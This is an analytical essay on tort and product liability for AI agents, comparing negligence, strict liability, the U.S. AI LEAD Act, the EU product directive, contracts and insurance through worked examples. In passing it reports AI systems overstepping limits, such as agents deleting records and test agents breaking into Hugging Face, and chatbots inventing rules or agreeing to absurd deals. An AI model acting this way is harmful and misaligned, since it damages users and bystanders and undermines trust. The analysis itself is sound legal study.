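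The case also shows how much a victim may depend on the maker for evidence. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the trial judge penalised Tesla for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had said did not exist. The researcher could examine the car's computer, but the victim of a hosted AI agent usually has nothing comparable to examine, because the records are on the developer's servers.

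### Is an AI agent a product?

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that existing tort law needs only modest changes to deal with AI. He disagrees with the many scholars who think AI is too opaque and unpredictable for the old rules, because courts already handle similar uncertainty in medical cases, where it may be unclear whether better treatment would have saved the patient.

To win a product liability claim, a victim must show that the agent is a product, that the developer sold it, and that a defect in the agent as sold caused the harm. Courts have traditionally thought of products as physical objects. The argument that an agent is a service is strongest when its developer runs it and charges for the output, which is how businesses rent many agents today. Herbosch still expects courts to treat agents as products.

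Early decisions give him some support. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 federal ruling that a chatbot was a product and a Missouri decision that a ride-hailing app was one too. But a California court refused to treat social media platforms as products, while letting negligence claims against them continue.

### What counts as a defect?

An agent rarely has a manufacturing defect in the ordinary sense, because each copy of a model is the same. Herbosch proposes treating inadequate training data as such a defect. This would help victims, since the developer would be liable however careful it had been, but a court would still need a standard for adequate data. Choosing data also looks more like designing a car than building one with rotten wood. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) likewise counts the choice of training data as part of an AI system's design.

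Design claims therefore matter most. Some states, including Florida, also let victims argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. That test would be easy to apply to a shopping agent that emptied its user's bank account. It is less helpful when an agent restructures a database, because few consumers have expectations about that.

The other test concerns what the developer should have done differently. One fairly easy proposal is that an agent should ask for approval before deleting anything, but Herbosch notes that AI systems can make different kinds of mistakes, whose relative importance depends on the task. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands, ten of which would destroy something valuable. The developer can choose between two versions, and each needless interruption costs the user $10.

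| | Cautious version | Quick version |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive commands it fails to stop | 1 | 4 |
| Harmless commands it interrupts | 500 | 20 |
| Total cost if each destructive command costs $5,000 | $10,000 | $20,200 |
| Total cost if each destructive command costs $500 | $5,500 | $2,200 |

The quick version looks defective for managing a company's records but sensible for tidying copies that are easy to replace. A court could hardly call the model defective in general, so it would have to consider which uses the developer sold the model for and what the developer told customers about its limits.

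Herbosch also thinks developers should limit the harm from mistakes they cannot prevent, much as carmakers must build cars that protect people in a crash. This standard is promising for agents. If an agent permanently deletes files when it could have moved them to a recoverable folder, a victim could call that a defect without explaining why the model deleted them. Like negligence, however, this standard would encourage better safeguards around the model more than better training.

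A victim who blames the harm on poor training must also show that a better method would have prevented it. Weil thinks this may be difficult with such opaque systems. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when insisting on strict proof would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. In one well-known case, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. This reasoning would help a victim who could show that the developer had skipped a standard test for the behaviour that hurt them, but victims would still have to show that the developer had done something wrong.

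### Harm without a sale

Ramakrishnan argues that product liability can only supplement negligence, because it applies only to harm from products that someone has sold or distributed. If a developer guards a model so poorly that an employee steals it and uses it to kill people, the developer has not sold anything. He sees similar problems when developers use models internally or publish their weights.

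In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was testing the agents internally, so even an obvious defect in them might not support a product claim. Similarly, a pedestrian hit by a carmaker's prototype might have no product claim, but can sue over the driving. Hugging Face would have to rely on negligence or some form of vicarious liability.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone may be able to download them for free. Courts could treat this as distribution, since a company that gives away free samples is not exempt. But the victim would still have to show which model caused the harm, and Ramakrishnan warns that strict liability could therefore encourage developers to publish. In the invented example below, publishing a model triples the harm it causes, but victims can trace only a fifth of that harm to the developer.

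| | Total harm | Harm victims can trace | Developer pays under strict liability | Developer pays under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted with reasonable care | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | $0 |
| Published carelessly | $30 million | $6 million | $6 million | $6 million |

Under strict liability, the developer saves $4 million by publishing the model, which is the more dangerous option, whereas under negligence it saves $6 million by hosting the model instead. The negligence result depends on courts recognising that publication was careless, which would be difficult if experts disagreed about the risk. Still, the example is a good reason not to assume that stricter liability always makes developers more cautious.

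Changes by the deployer raise a different problem, which is deciding what counts as an alteration. A car owner who fits bad brakes has plainly altered the car, but a deployer alters an agent's behaviour whenever it writes instructions, connects a tool or grants access to a database, all of which the developer expects. The developer would almost never be liable if every such change counted as an alteration, but might have to pay for harm caused by a deployer's dangerous setup if none did.

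### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate bill, S. 2937, would settle some of these questions by creating four federal claims against developers.

| Claim | What the victim must prove |
|---|---|
| Careless design | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the risk |
| Inadequate warning | The developer carelessly failed to warn of a risk it knew about or should have foreseen |
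| Broken promise | The product did not match a specific promise the developer had made about it |
| Defective product | The product was unreasonably dangerous when used, or misused in a foreseeable way |

In each case, the victim must also show that the failure or defect caused the harm. The victim does not have to identify an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Like Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, the bill also allows a defect to be inferred from the accident itself.

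The fourth claim is described as strict, and the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". But the bill does not explain how to decide whether a model is unreasonably dangerous. If courts again ask whether a safer design was available at reasonable cost, the fourth claim will add little to the first and will be much weaker than Trahan's draft bill, which does not require a defect.

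The bill's definitions are more helpful. They treat training, testing and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear as part of an AI system's design, so a developer could not argue that a behaviour was outside the design because nobody had intended it. The bill also covers financial losses, which would remove a major obstacle for the victims of agents. However, it lists only individuals and government lawyers as able to sue, so PocketOS and Hugging Face might be unable to sue under it, even though addressing harm to businesses is one of its stated aims.

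It is also doubtful whether the bill covers AI that a company builds for its own use. The bill's definition of a developer includes such a company, but the claims for careless design and defective products refer to the time of "sale or distribution".

A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system in a way the developer had not authorised or reasonably anticipated, or if it intentionally misused the system and caused harm by doing so. A business that rents an AI system would not be liable under the developer's rules "solely by reason of ownership or use", which is almost the opposite of New York's rule for cars.

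A victim could sue the deployer and the developer together, but the court would have to dismiss the deployer if it asked and all of these conditions were met:

- the developer was a party to the case and within the court's jurisdiction
- the developer could pay any likely judgment
- the deployer had neither substantially modified nor intentionally misused the system

If the developer could not be made to pay for the harm, perhaps because it was bankrupt or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer could have to pay instead. The deployer could then try to recover that money and its legal costs from the developer. This would give businesses a reason to choose developers that can afford to pay, and to be wary of a free model from an obscure foreign company. It would not necessarily lead them to choose a safer model.

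### Europe's new product rules

The EU's Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law and explicitly treats software as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider how any ability to learn after release affects the product's safety. A maker also remains liable for defects caused by updates it controls.

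Victims would have an easier time than under most American rules. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply or if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the harm. They can also presume a defect or causation when a case is too technically complex for the victim to prove and the claim seems likely to be right. The company may try to rebut these presumptions.

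The directive would also have changed the result in *Benavides*. It does not reduce a maker's liability to the victim when a third party contributed to the harm, so Tesla would have owed the full compensation for the crash and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee.

However, only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers injuries, property damage and lost data, but excludes property used only for business and data used even partly for business. The table compares how the directive and the AI LEAD Act would handle some difficult cases.

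| Case | AI LEAD Act | Directive 2024/2853 |
|---|---|---|
| A rented agent deletes a company's records | Covers the loss, but the company may be unable to sue | Does not apply |
| An agent under test harms a person outside the company | Unclear, because nobody sold or distributed it | May apply if the company had put the agent into service |
| A published model harms a person | May apply if publication counts as distribution | Applies unless the developer supplied free, open-source software outside commercial activity |
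| A deployer carelessly gives an agent too much access | Deployer usually not liable | Left to national law |

The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have mattered for the last row. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022, on the same day as the new product rules. It would have applied to deployers as well as developers. Once a victim had proved certain kinds of carelessness, courts could have presumed that the carelessness caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. EU law now has common rules for makers of AI, but a victim who blames a deployer's carelessness must rely on national law.

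### If the maker pays instead of the deployer

Product liability directly pressures the company that can improve the training, while owner liability does so only indirectly. But if product liability replaces deployer liability, the deployer loses much of its reason to be careful. In the earlier monitoring example, a deployer that paid for the whole $1 million loss could save $5,000 a year by spending $2,000 on monitoring. If it paid for none of the loss, monitoring would save it nothing, and it probably wouldn't monitor its agent.

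The developer could restore some of that incentive through its prices. If it expected to pay for the loss, it could offer a $3,000 discount to customers who monitored their agents. The customer would gain $1,000 and the developer $2,000. This could work for a hosted agent if the developer could check that customers used an approval setting, but a developer that publishes a model has no continuing bill to discount. The developer could also forbid dangerous uses, and a customer who deliberately ignored the rules would then risk liability for misuse. Under the U.S. Senate bill, though, a customer who forgot to remove an agent's access would not have intentionally misused it.

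A worse problem for victims is that the court would have to dismiss the deployer if the developer was available to be sued, even if the developer then won. Suppose a well-designed agent deletes a patient's records because a clinic gave it reckless permissions. The court dismisses the clinic, the developer shows that the agent was not defective, and the patient receives nothing under the bill. The patient could probably still sue the clinic for negligence under state law, since the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict, but the clinic would undoubtedly argue that they do.

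If both companies remain liable, a jury can divide the fault between them, as one did between McGee and Tesla. In the monitoring example, a deployer that expected to bear 67 percent of the loss would save $3,350 and would pay for the monitoring. If it expected to bear less than 40 percent, it would not pay for monitoring unless doing so also protected it from being found careless. Making each company liable for the full loss would give the deployer more reason to monitor, especially when the developer could not pay.

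## What each rule would lead a deployer to spend

A liability rule encourages a precaution only if the precaution saves the deployer more than it costs. An example with invented figures shows how much a deployer's spending would vary from rule to rule.

A company runs an agent that has a 4 percent chance each year of causing $50 million in harm to outsiders. Monitoring the agent and narrowing its permissions would reduce that chance to 1 percent. Renting a better-aligned model as well would reduce it to 0.4 percent. The better model reduces the risk by stopping to ask when it is unsure, so it helps only if somebody is there to answer.

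| Precautions | Yearly cost | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 4% | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Monitoring and narrow permissions | $0.4 million | 1% | $0.5 million | $0.9 million |
| The same, with a better model | $0.6 million | 0.4% | $0.2 million | $0.8 million |

### The deployer's cheapest choice

The deployer considers only what it would have to pay. The next table gives those amounts in millions of dollars a year, assuming each rule applies on its own and victims always sue. Courts can judge whether the deployer monitored the agent properly, but not whether it should have rented a different model. If a rule requires someone to have been negligent, courts treat the agent's own conduct as negligent.

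| Rule | No precautions | Monitoring | Monitoring and better model | Deployer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, ample assets | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Monitoring |
| Strict liability, ample assets | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Both |
| Strict liability, $5 million in assets | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.62 | Neither |
| Owner-liability statute, $1 million cap | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.60 | Neither |
| Family purpose doctrine, household with $200,000 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Neither |
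| Strict liability, but a fellow-servant style defence defeats three-quarters of claims | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.65 | Neither |
| Strict liability, full insurance, same premium for everyone | 2.00 | 2.40 | 2.60 | Neither |
| Strict liability, full insurance, premium based on monitoring | 2.00 | 0.90 | 1.10 | Monitoring |
| Strict liability, full insurance, premium based on monitoring and model | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Both |
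| Maker liability alone | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Neither |

Under negligence, a deployer that monitors its agent owes nothing, so it would gain nothing by spending another $200,000 on the better model. Strict liability would make the better model worth the extra money, whether the rule resembled the railroad fire statutes or an owner-liability statute without a cap. German keeper liability would not, because its caps are far below $50 million.

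Most of the other results depend on what share of the harm the deployer expects to pay for. Monitoring costs $400,000 and prevents $1.5 million in expected harm, so it pays off if the deployer expects to bear at least 27 percent of the loss. The better model costs $200,000 and prevents another $300,000, so it pays off only if that share is at least 67 percent. These thresholds are the same whether a cap, a lack of assets, a legal defence or a jury's division of fault reduces the deployer's share. If the jury assigned the deployer 67 percent of the fault, the share the driver received in *Benavides*, the better model would save it just $1,000 a year.

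In this example, weak liability discourages spending on alignment before spending on monitoring. That won't always be true, but it is likely wherever deployers take the most effective precautions first, which leaves less harm for a better model to prevent.

The inference of negligence that helped elevator passengers would not change this much. It would help victims when the deployer had not monitored its agent, but a deployer with good records could usually rebut the inference. A deployer that monitored its agent would buy the better model only if it expected to lose at least two-thirds of cases despite the monitoring.

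In theory, negligence gives poorer companies a better incentive to take precautions than strict liability does, but here the advantage is small. A deployer with $5 million would take no precautions under either rule, because it expects to lose only $200,000 a year. Only a deployer with between $10 million and $13.3 million would monitor under negligence but not under strict liability.

The row for the owner-liability statute slightly understates the precautions a deployer would take under real statutes. The caps in California and Florida do not cover an owner's own negligence, so the deployer would still monitor its agent to avoid an ordinary negligence claim. But the capped statute would give it little reason to do more. Once the deployer was monitoring, the $200,000 model would reduce its expected payments under the statute by only $6,000 a year.

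Few households could cause $50 million in harm. If we divide all the figures by 1,000, a family's agent might cause $50,000 in harm, while monitoring would cost $400 a year and the better model another $200. A family with enough money to pay for the harm should buy both. But adding the better model would leave the family only $100 a year better off, and they would first have to find out which model was better.

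With full insurance and the same premium for everyone, the deployer pays $2 million whatever it does. If the insurer can check the deployer's monitoring but can't tell one model from another, the result is the same as under negligence. Insurance therefore improves alignment only if insurers can judge models better than courts can.

The example is unfavorable to developer liability because it assumes that the better model reduces harm only when someone monitors it. If the model were also safer without monitoring, holding only the developer liable would prevent some of the harm.

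In the example, negligence achieves $1.1 million of the $1.2 million that the best precautions could save, and legal costs could easily outweigh the other $100,000. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) estimate that it takes more than a dollar in legal expenses, on average, to transfer a dollar to the victim of a product accident. If strict liability for agents cost as much to administer, compensating victims for the remaining $200,000 in expected damages would take at least $200,000 in legal expenses, twice strict liability's $100,000 advantage over negligence. Negligence cases are also expensive, because lawyers have to argue about fault, but fewer victims would sue a deployer they knew had been careful. The best argument for strict liability is therefore its effect on developers.

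### A developer with 100 customers

Suppose one developer supplies 100 of these deployers, which all monitor their agents and use the better model. Together they still cause $20 million in expected harm each year. The developer could prevent half of that harm, or $10 million a year, by spending $4 million a year on safety research. Each deployer would save only $100,000 a year, so none of them would pay for the research alone.

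The developer could fund the research by charging each deployer another $60,000. It would collect $6 million and keep $2 million after research costs, and each deployer would still gain $40,000. This works only if deployers have to pay for the harm. Under negligence they owe nothing as long as they monitor their agents, so the research is worth nothing to them and the developer can't charge for it. If the developer were strictly liable, the research would save it the $10 million directly.

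Product liability might not have the same effect. Guerra and colleagues point out that an accident in circumstances nobody anticipated does not show that the product had a design flaw, for example when a self-driving car meets an unusually slippery stretch of road. A developer could therefore avoid paying for many of the failures that the $4 million would prevent.

*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) models a competitive market in which people buy a dangerous product and may hurt strangers with it. If users can pay for all the harm, the maker doesn't need to be liable, because users' own liability leads them to take proper care, demand the right safety features and buy the right amount. However, the model assumes that buyers can see exactly how safe a product is, and most of the agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* lacked safety evaluations.

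When a user can't pay for the whole loss, Hay and Spier propose that the user pay as much as possible and the maker cover the rest. A deployer with $5 million would owe the first $5 million of a $50 million loss, and the developer would owe the other $45 million. To cover its expected cost, the developer would have to charge this deployer an extra $1.8 million a year without monitoring, $450,000 with monitoring, or $180,000 with both precautions. At these prices, the deployer would choose both, just as a rich deployer would under strict liability.

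If the developer charged the same price whatever precautions the deployer took, the poor deployer would still take neither precaution. Hay and Spier note that manufacturers usually can't control how customers use a product after the sale. The developer of a hosted agent often can, since it can see whether a customer requires human approval for destructive commands, so their rule may suit hosted agents better than lawnmowers, one of their examples. The AI LEAD Act nearly reverses their order of liability, because it generally dismisses the deployer when the developer can pay.

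Hay and Spier also warn that the rule can drive away customers whose use does more good than harm. Suppose 90 businesses use an agent to sort invoices, each causing $1,000 in expected harm, and ten use it for dangerous work, each causing $91,000. None of them can pay for the harm. A developer that charged everyone for the average expected harm would add $10,000 to each bill. A business that gained $5,000 from sorting invoices would leave, although the benefit was five times the harm, while the dangerous users might stay. The developer could avoid this by charging according to the task.

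### Will bargaining and competition pay for safety?

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer and several competing deployers. The deployers pay for accidents, and the developer invests in safety so it can charge them higher fees. Because the two sides bargain over those fees, the developer receives only part of the value of its safety work and may do too little of it. In the example with 100 customers, the developer would pay for the research only if it could collect at least 40 percent of the $10 million saved.

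In Tsoy's model, developers also invest more in safety when customers pay a subscription plus the cost of running the AI. A higher charge for each use makes customers use the AI less.

In the model, deployers' ability to switch to a rival lowers the developer's fees but doesn't change its safety spending, because it doesn't change how much extra safety is worth to deployers. This result assumes that deployers already know how safe each AI model is. If they learn mainly from accidents, fear of losing them could give the developer another reason to be careful. That fear would be weaker if deployers had built their systems around one AI model and would find it expensive to switch.

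Tsoy also finds that if a regulator moved some of the existing liability from the deployers to the developer, fees would rise but safety spending would stay the same, because both sides would anticipate the change when they negotiated. Legislators could worry much less about which company to make liable if this were generally true, but it depends on the two sides negotiating over the deployer's precautions as well as the price. A corner shop that accepts a developer's standard terms negotiates neither. The model also leaves out catastrophes, which the parties might be unable to pay for.

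### When contracts block the incentive

A deployer could ask the developer for an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. If the developer promised to cover the whole $50 million, it would have the same reason to reduce the risk as if the law had made it liable.

Hyperdimensional suggested in 2025 that AI systems could negotiate such promises for each use. A developer might offer a florist millions of dollars in cover but give a hospital much less. In exchange, the law would protect developers from tort claims. Cloud companies already indemnify customers for low-risk uses, which provides some precedent.

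Current contracts usually do the opposite. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), by the law firm Clifford Chance, suppliers typically exclude liability for lost profits and lost data, which are among the losses a faulty agent is most likely to cause, and cap their total liability at the fees the customer has paid. The firm's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) adds that even a customer that configured its agent correctly may bear the whole loss. Indemnities are usually narrow and may cover only intellectual property claims.

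The contract company Common Paper reports that, in its 2026 data, 99 percent of online software contracts set the general liability cap as a multiple of fees, and 96 percent set it equal to the fees paid over one year or some other period.

The customer can then recover no more than it has paid. If each of the 100 deployers paid $1 million in fees, the developer would owe at most $1 million for a $50 million loss. It would expect to pay all 100 customers a total of $400,000 a year, and the safety research would cost $4 million to reduce that by $200,000.

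Some contracts make the customer protect the supplier. The security firm PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk* quotes terms from Docker, a software company, that disclaim liability for an agent's actions "regardless of whether such actions were authorized, anticipated, or foreseeable". The customer must also defend Docker against third-party claims.

Such a clause is not always harmful. If the law made the developer strictly liable and the deployer had only $5 million, the deployer would reimburse the developer up to that amount and the developer would bear the rest, which is how Hay and Spier would divide the loss. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would void these clauses and exempt deployers from its strict liability. That would protect small firms from contracts they can't negotiate, but it would remove a reason for them to be careful.

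An indemnity is also worth only as much as the company behind it can pay, so the law firm Honigman's *AI insurance gap* advises businesses to check that a supplier's insurance covers AI claims. It adds that standard contracts leave deployers responsible for the harm, even though deployers can't see how suppliers trained their models.

Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, thinks it made some sense for suppliers to accept little responsibility for generative AI, because customers knew they had to check its output. That reasoning is weaker for an agent that can send a payment before the customer checks it.

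Aircraft autopilots are a discouraging example. Guerra and colleagues attribute the manufacturers' early success in avoiding liability partly to carefully written disclaimers and warnings. The manufacturers also fought claims aggressively and rarely settled, which produced legal precedents in their favour.

Contracts also do nothing by themselves for a stranger who is harmed, because they allocate losses only between the deployer and the provider, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out. If neither company owed the victim anything, neither would need an indemnity. A reader of Hyperdimensional similarly objected that bystanders have no duty to contract with an AI company, and that the terms they would accept depend on what they could win in court without a contract.

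### Liability can discourage investigation

The arithmetic so far assumes that companies know their risks. But a company may be legally safer if it never investigates them, as Shavell pointed out about safety research. Ramakrishnan adds that test results can help victims prove what caused their harm. If the results show that the company knew of the risk, they can also lead to punitive damages, which courts add to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant.

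Suppose a strictly liable developer's agents cause $20 million in expected harm a year, but victims can prove the cause of only 30 percent of it, so the developer expects to pay $6 million. A $1 million investigation would prevent $5 million in harm, but victims could use the resulting documents to prove the cause of 60 percent of the remaining $15 million. The developer would then pay $10 million, including the cost of the investigation. That is $4 million more than it would pay without investigating, even though the investigation would produce a net gain of $4 million for society.

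Other industries have the same problem, but regulators often require companies in those industries to test products or report dangers. Ramakrishnan notes that AI developers face no comparable requirements. Much of the expertise is also inside the AI companies, so outsiders can't easily do the work instead.

Switching between negligence and strict liability would not solve this. Under negligence, evidence of what the company knew is more damaging, but the company can use a good investigation to show that it took care. Under strict liability, evidence about the cause is more damaging because it can be enough to make the company pay. Evidence of what the company knew still matters, because it can lead to punitive damages.

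Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate and disclose harm, or that don't hire independent experts to look for it. In the example, doubling the damages for a developer that had not investigated would raise its bill from $6 million to $12 million, making the $10 million investigation the cheaper choice. He also suggests penalties for a developer that causes a catastrophe after omitting a precaution a comparable rival had used. That would give a company with a good safety method a reason to publicise it, since its rivals would have to match it. But he doubts such changes would be enough without regulation.

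### Precautions for show

Under negligence, a deployer may also spend money on precautions that impress a court but prevent little harm. In the original example, suppose the deployer could spend $100,000 on written policies and dashboards that left the risk at 4 percent. If courts accepted these as reasonable care in nine cases out of ten, the deployer would expect to pay $200,000 in damages, for a total of $300,000, compared with $400,000 for real monitoring.

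Strict liability removes this temptation, because the deployer would still have to pay for the harm. But an insurer that based its premiums on the same policies and dashboards would bring it back. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that critics have found insurers encouraging customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

### When nobody can pay for the harm

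A deployer with $50 million can pay for the accident in the example, but some accidents would bankrupt even a large developer. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways, each with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe would cause $1 trillion in damage under the first release and $5 trillion under the second, which is more profitable. A strictly liable developer would lose everything in either catastrophe, so it would choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, Ramakrishnan adds, the company's lawyers could argue for adopting the best safety practices, because following them might save it from bankruptcy.

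Liability can even make a company more reckless after an accident. A developer worth $5 billion might cause $6 billion in harm and face trial two years later. Its owners would lose everything if business continued as usual. A dangerous project with a one-in-five chance of earning $10 billion could let them keep the company, and they would have little left to lose if it hurt someone. Ramakrishnan fears that a developer in this position might race even faster to build more powerful AI.

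Weil proposes awarding punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of catastrophe. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer expects to pay only $5 million. If the same flaw causes a $1 million accident about once every ten years, a court could make up the missing $95 million a year by adding $950 million to each award, which the developer could afford.

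Courts would be unlikely to award so much. Florida's usual limit of three times the victim's loss would allow only $3 million. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the loss would be constitutional. Punitive damages also normally require outrageous conduct or reckless indifference, so a careful developer would not owe them. And if a minor accident could cost $950 million, a developer would have a strong incentive to hide it.

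Compulsory insurance would make companies pay before an accident happens. In the original example, a deployer with $5 million that had to buy full cover would choose both precautions, provided the premium depended on them. A company that could not afford the premium would have to stop using the agent, which would be the right result if the agent was worth less than the harm it was likely to cause. Studies of drivers suggest that insurance sometimes makes people less careful, so the effect on deployers' precautions would depend heavily on how insurers set their prices.

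Trout proposes requiring developers to carry insurance only for catastrophes, because market pressure and ordinary liability already do more to control smaller risks. The ideal insurer would be a specialised mutual, owned by the few developers it covered. A developer could not meet the requirement through its own insurance company. A shared insurer would have good reason to fund safety research that no single developer would pay for, because it would benefit from fewer accidents at every developer it covered.

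Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, but acknowledges that insurance has limits. Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion in cover. For the developer facing a possible $100 billion catastrophe, that would raise the amount available to victims from $5 billion to $25 billion, a quarter of the harm. Existing policies also exclude failures of critical infrastructure. Trout thinks companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft could pay $20 billion themselves, so the main benefit of insuring them would be to counter overconfidence and competitive pressure.

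Regulation can work even when a company could never pay for the harm. A rule requiring both precautions would cost the deployer in the example $600,000 whether it had $5 million or $5 billion. The regulator would have to know which model was better, and the courts in the example do not know this. But it could test the model once, before any accident, for all 100 deployers.

Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards reduce total safety spending in the model only if they are so strict that companies leave the market. A subsidy could help pay for research that benefits every deployer, and the government could recover some of the money by taxing the companies involved.

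### Has liability changed what AI companies do?

The clearest evidence that AI companies respond to liability is the contracts they write to avoid it. There is much less evidence that liability has made their products safer.

Haykel describes several companies that acted quickly after embarrassing failures. Amazon updated Alexa after it told a child to touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug. A Chevrolet dealership disabled a chatbot that had agreed to sell a $70,000 car for $1. The coding company Cursor gave refunds and promised to label AI-written replies after its support chatbot invented a rule and customers cancelled their subscriptions. Haykel mentions no lawsuit in these cases, so bad publicity and lost customers may have been enough to prompt these responses.

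Lawsuits can also damage a company's reputation, and Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that this deters companies more than the money they have to pay. He also reports that several developers now have safeguards to detect mental distress in users. Families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI over suicides, but the companies were also facing public criticism and new legislation, so it is hard to know how much the lawsuits contributed to the safeguards.

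Fear of liability can also make a model less useful. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, contrasts frank information with "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability".

No study appears to have compared AI companies under different liability rules, as Chelius and Fishback did for factories and mines. Developers would be difficult to compare this way because they usually sell the same model in every state. Comparing deployers would be easier, because their permissions and monitoring may differ between states even when they rent the same model.
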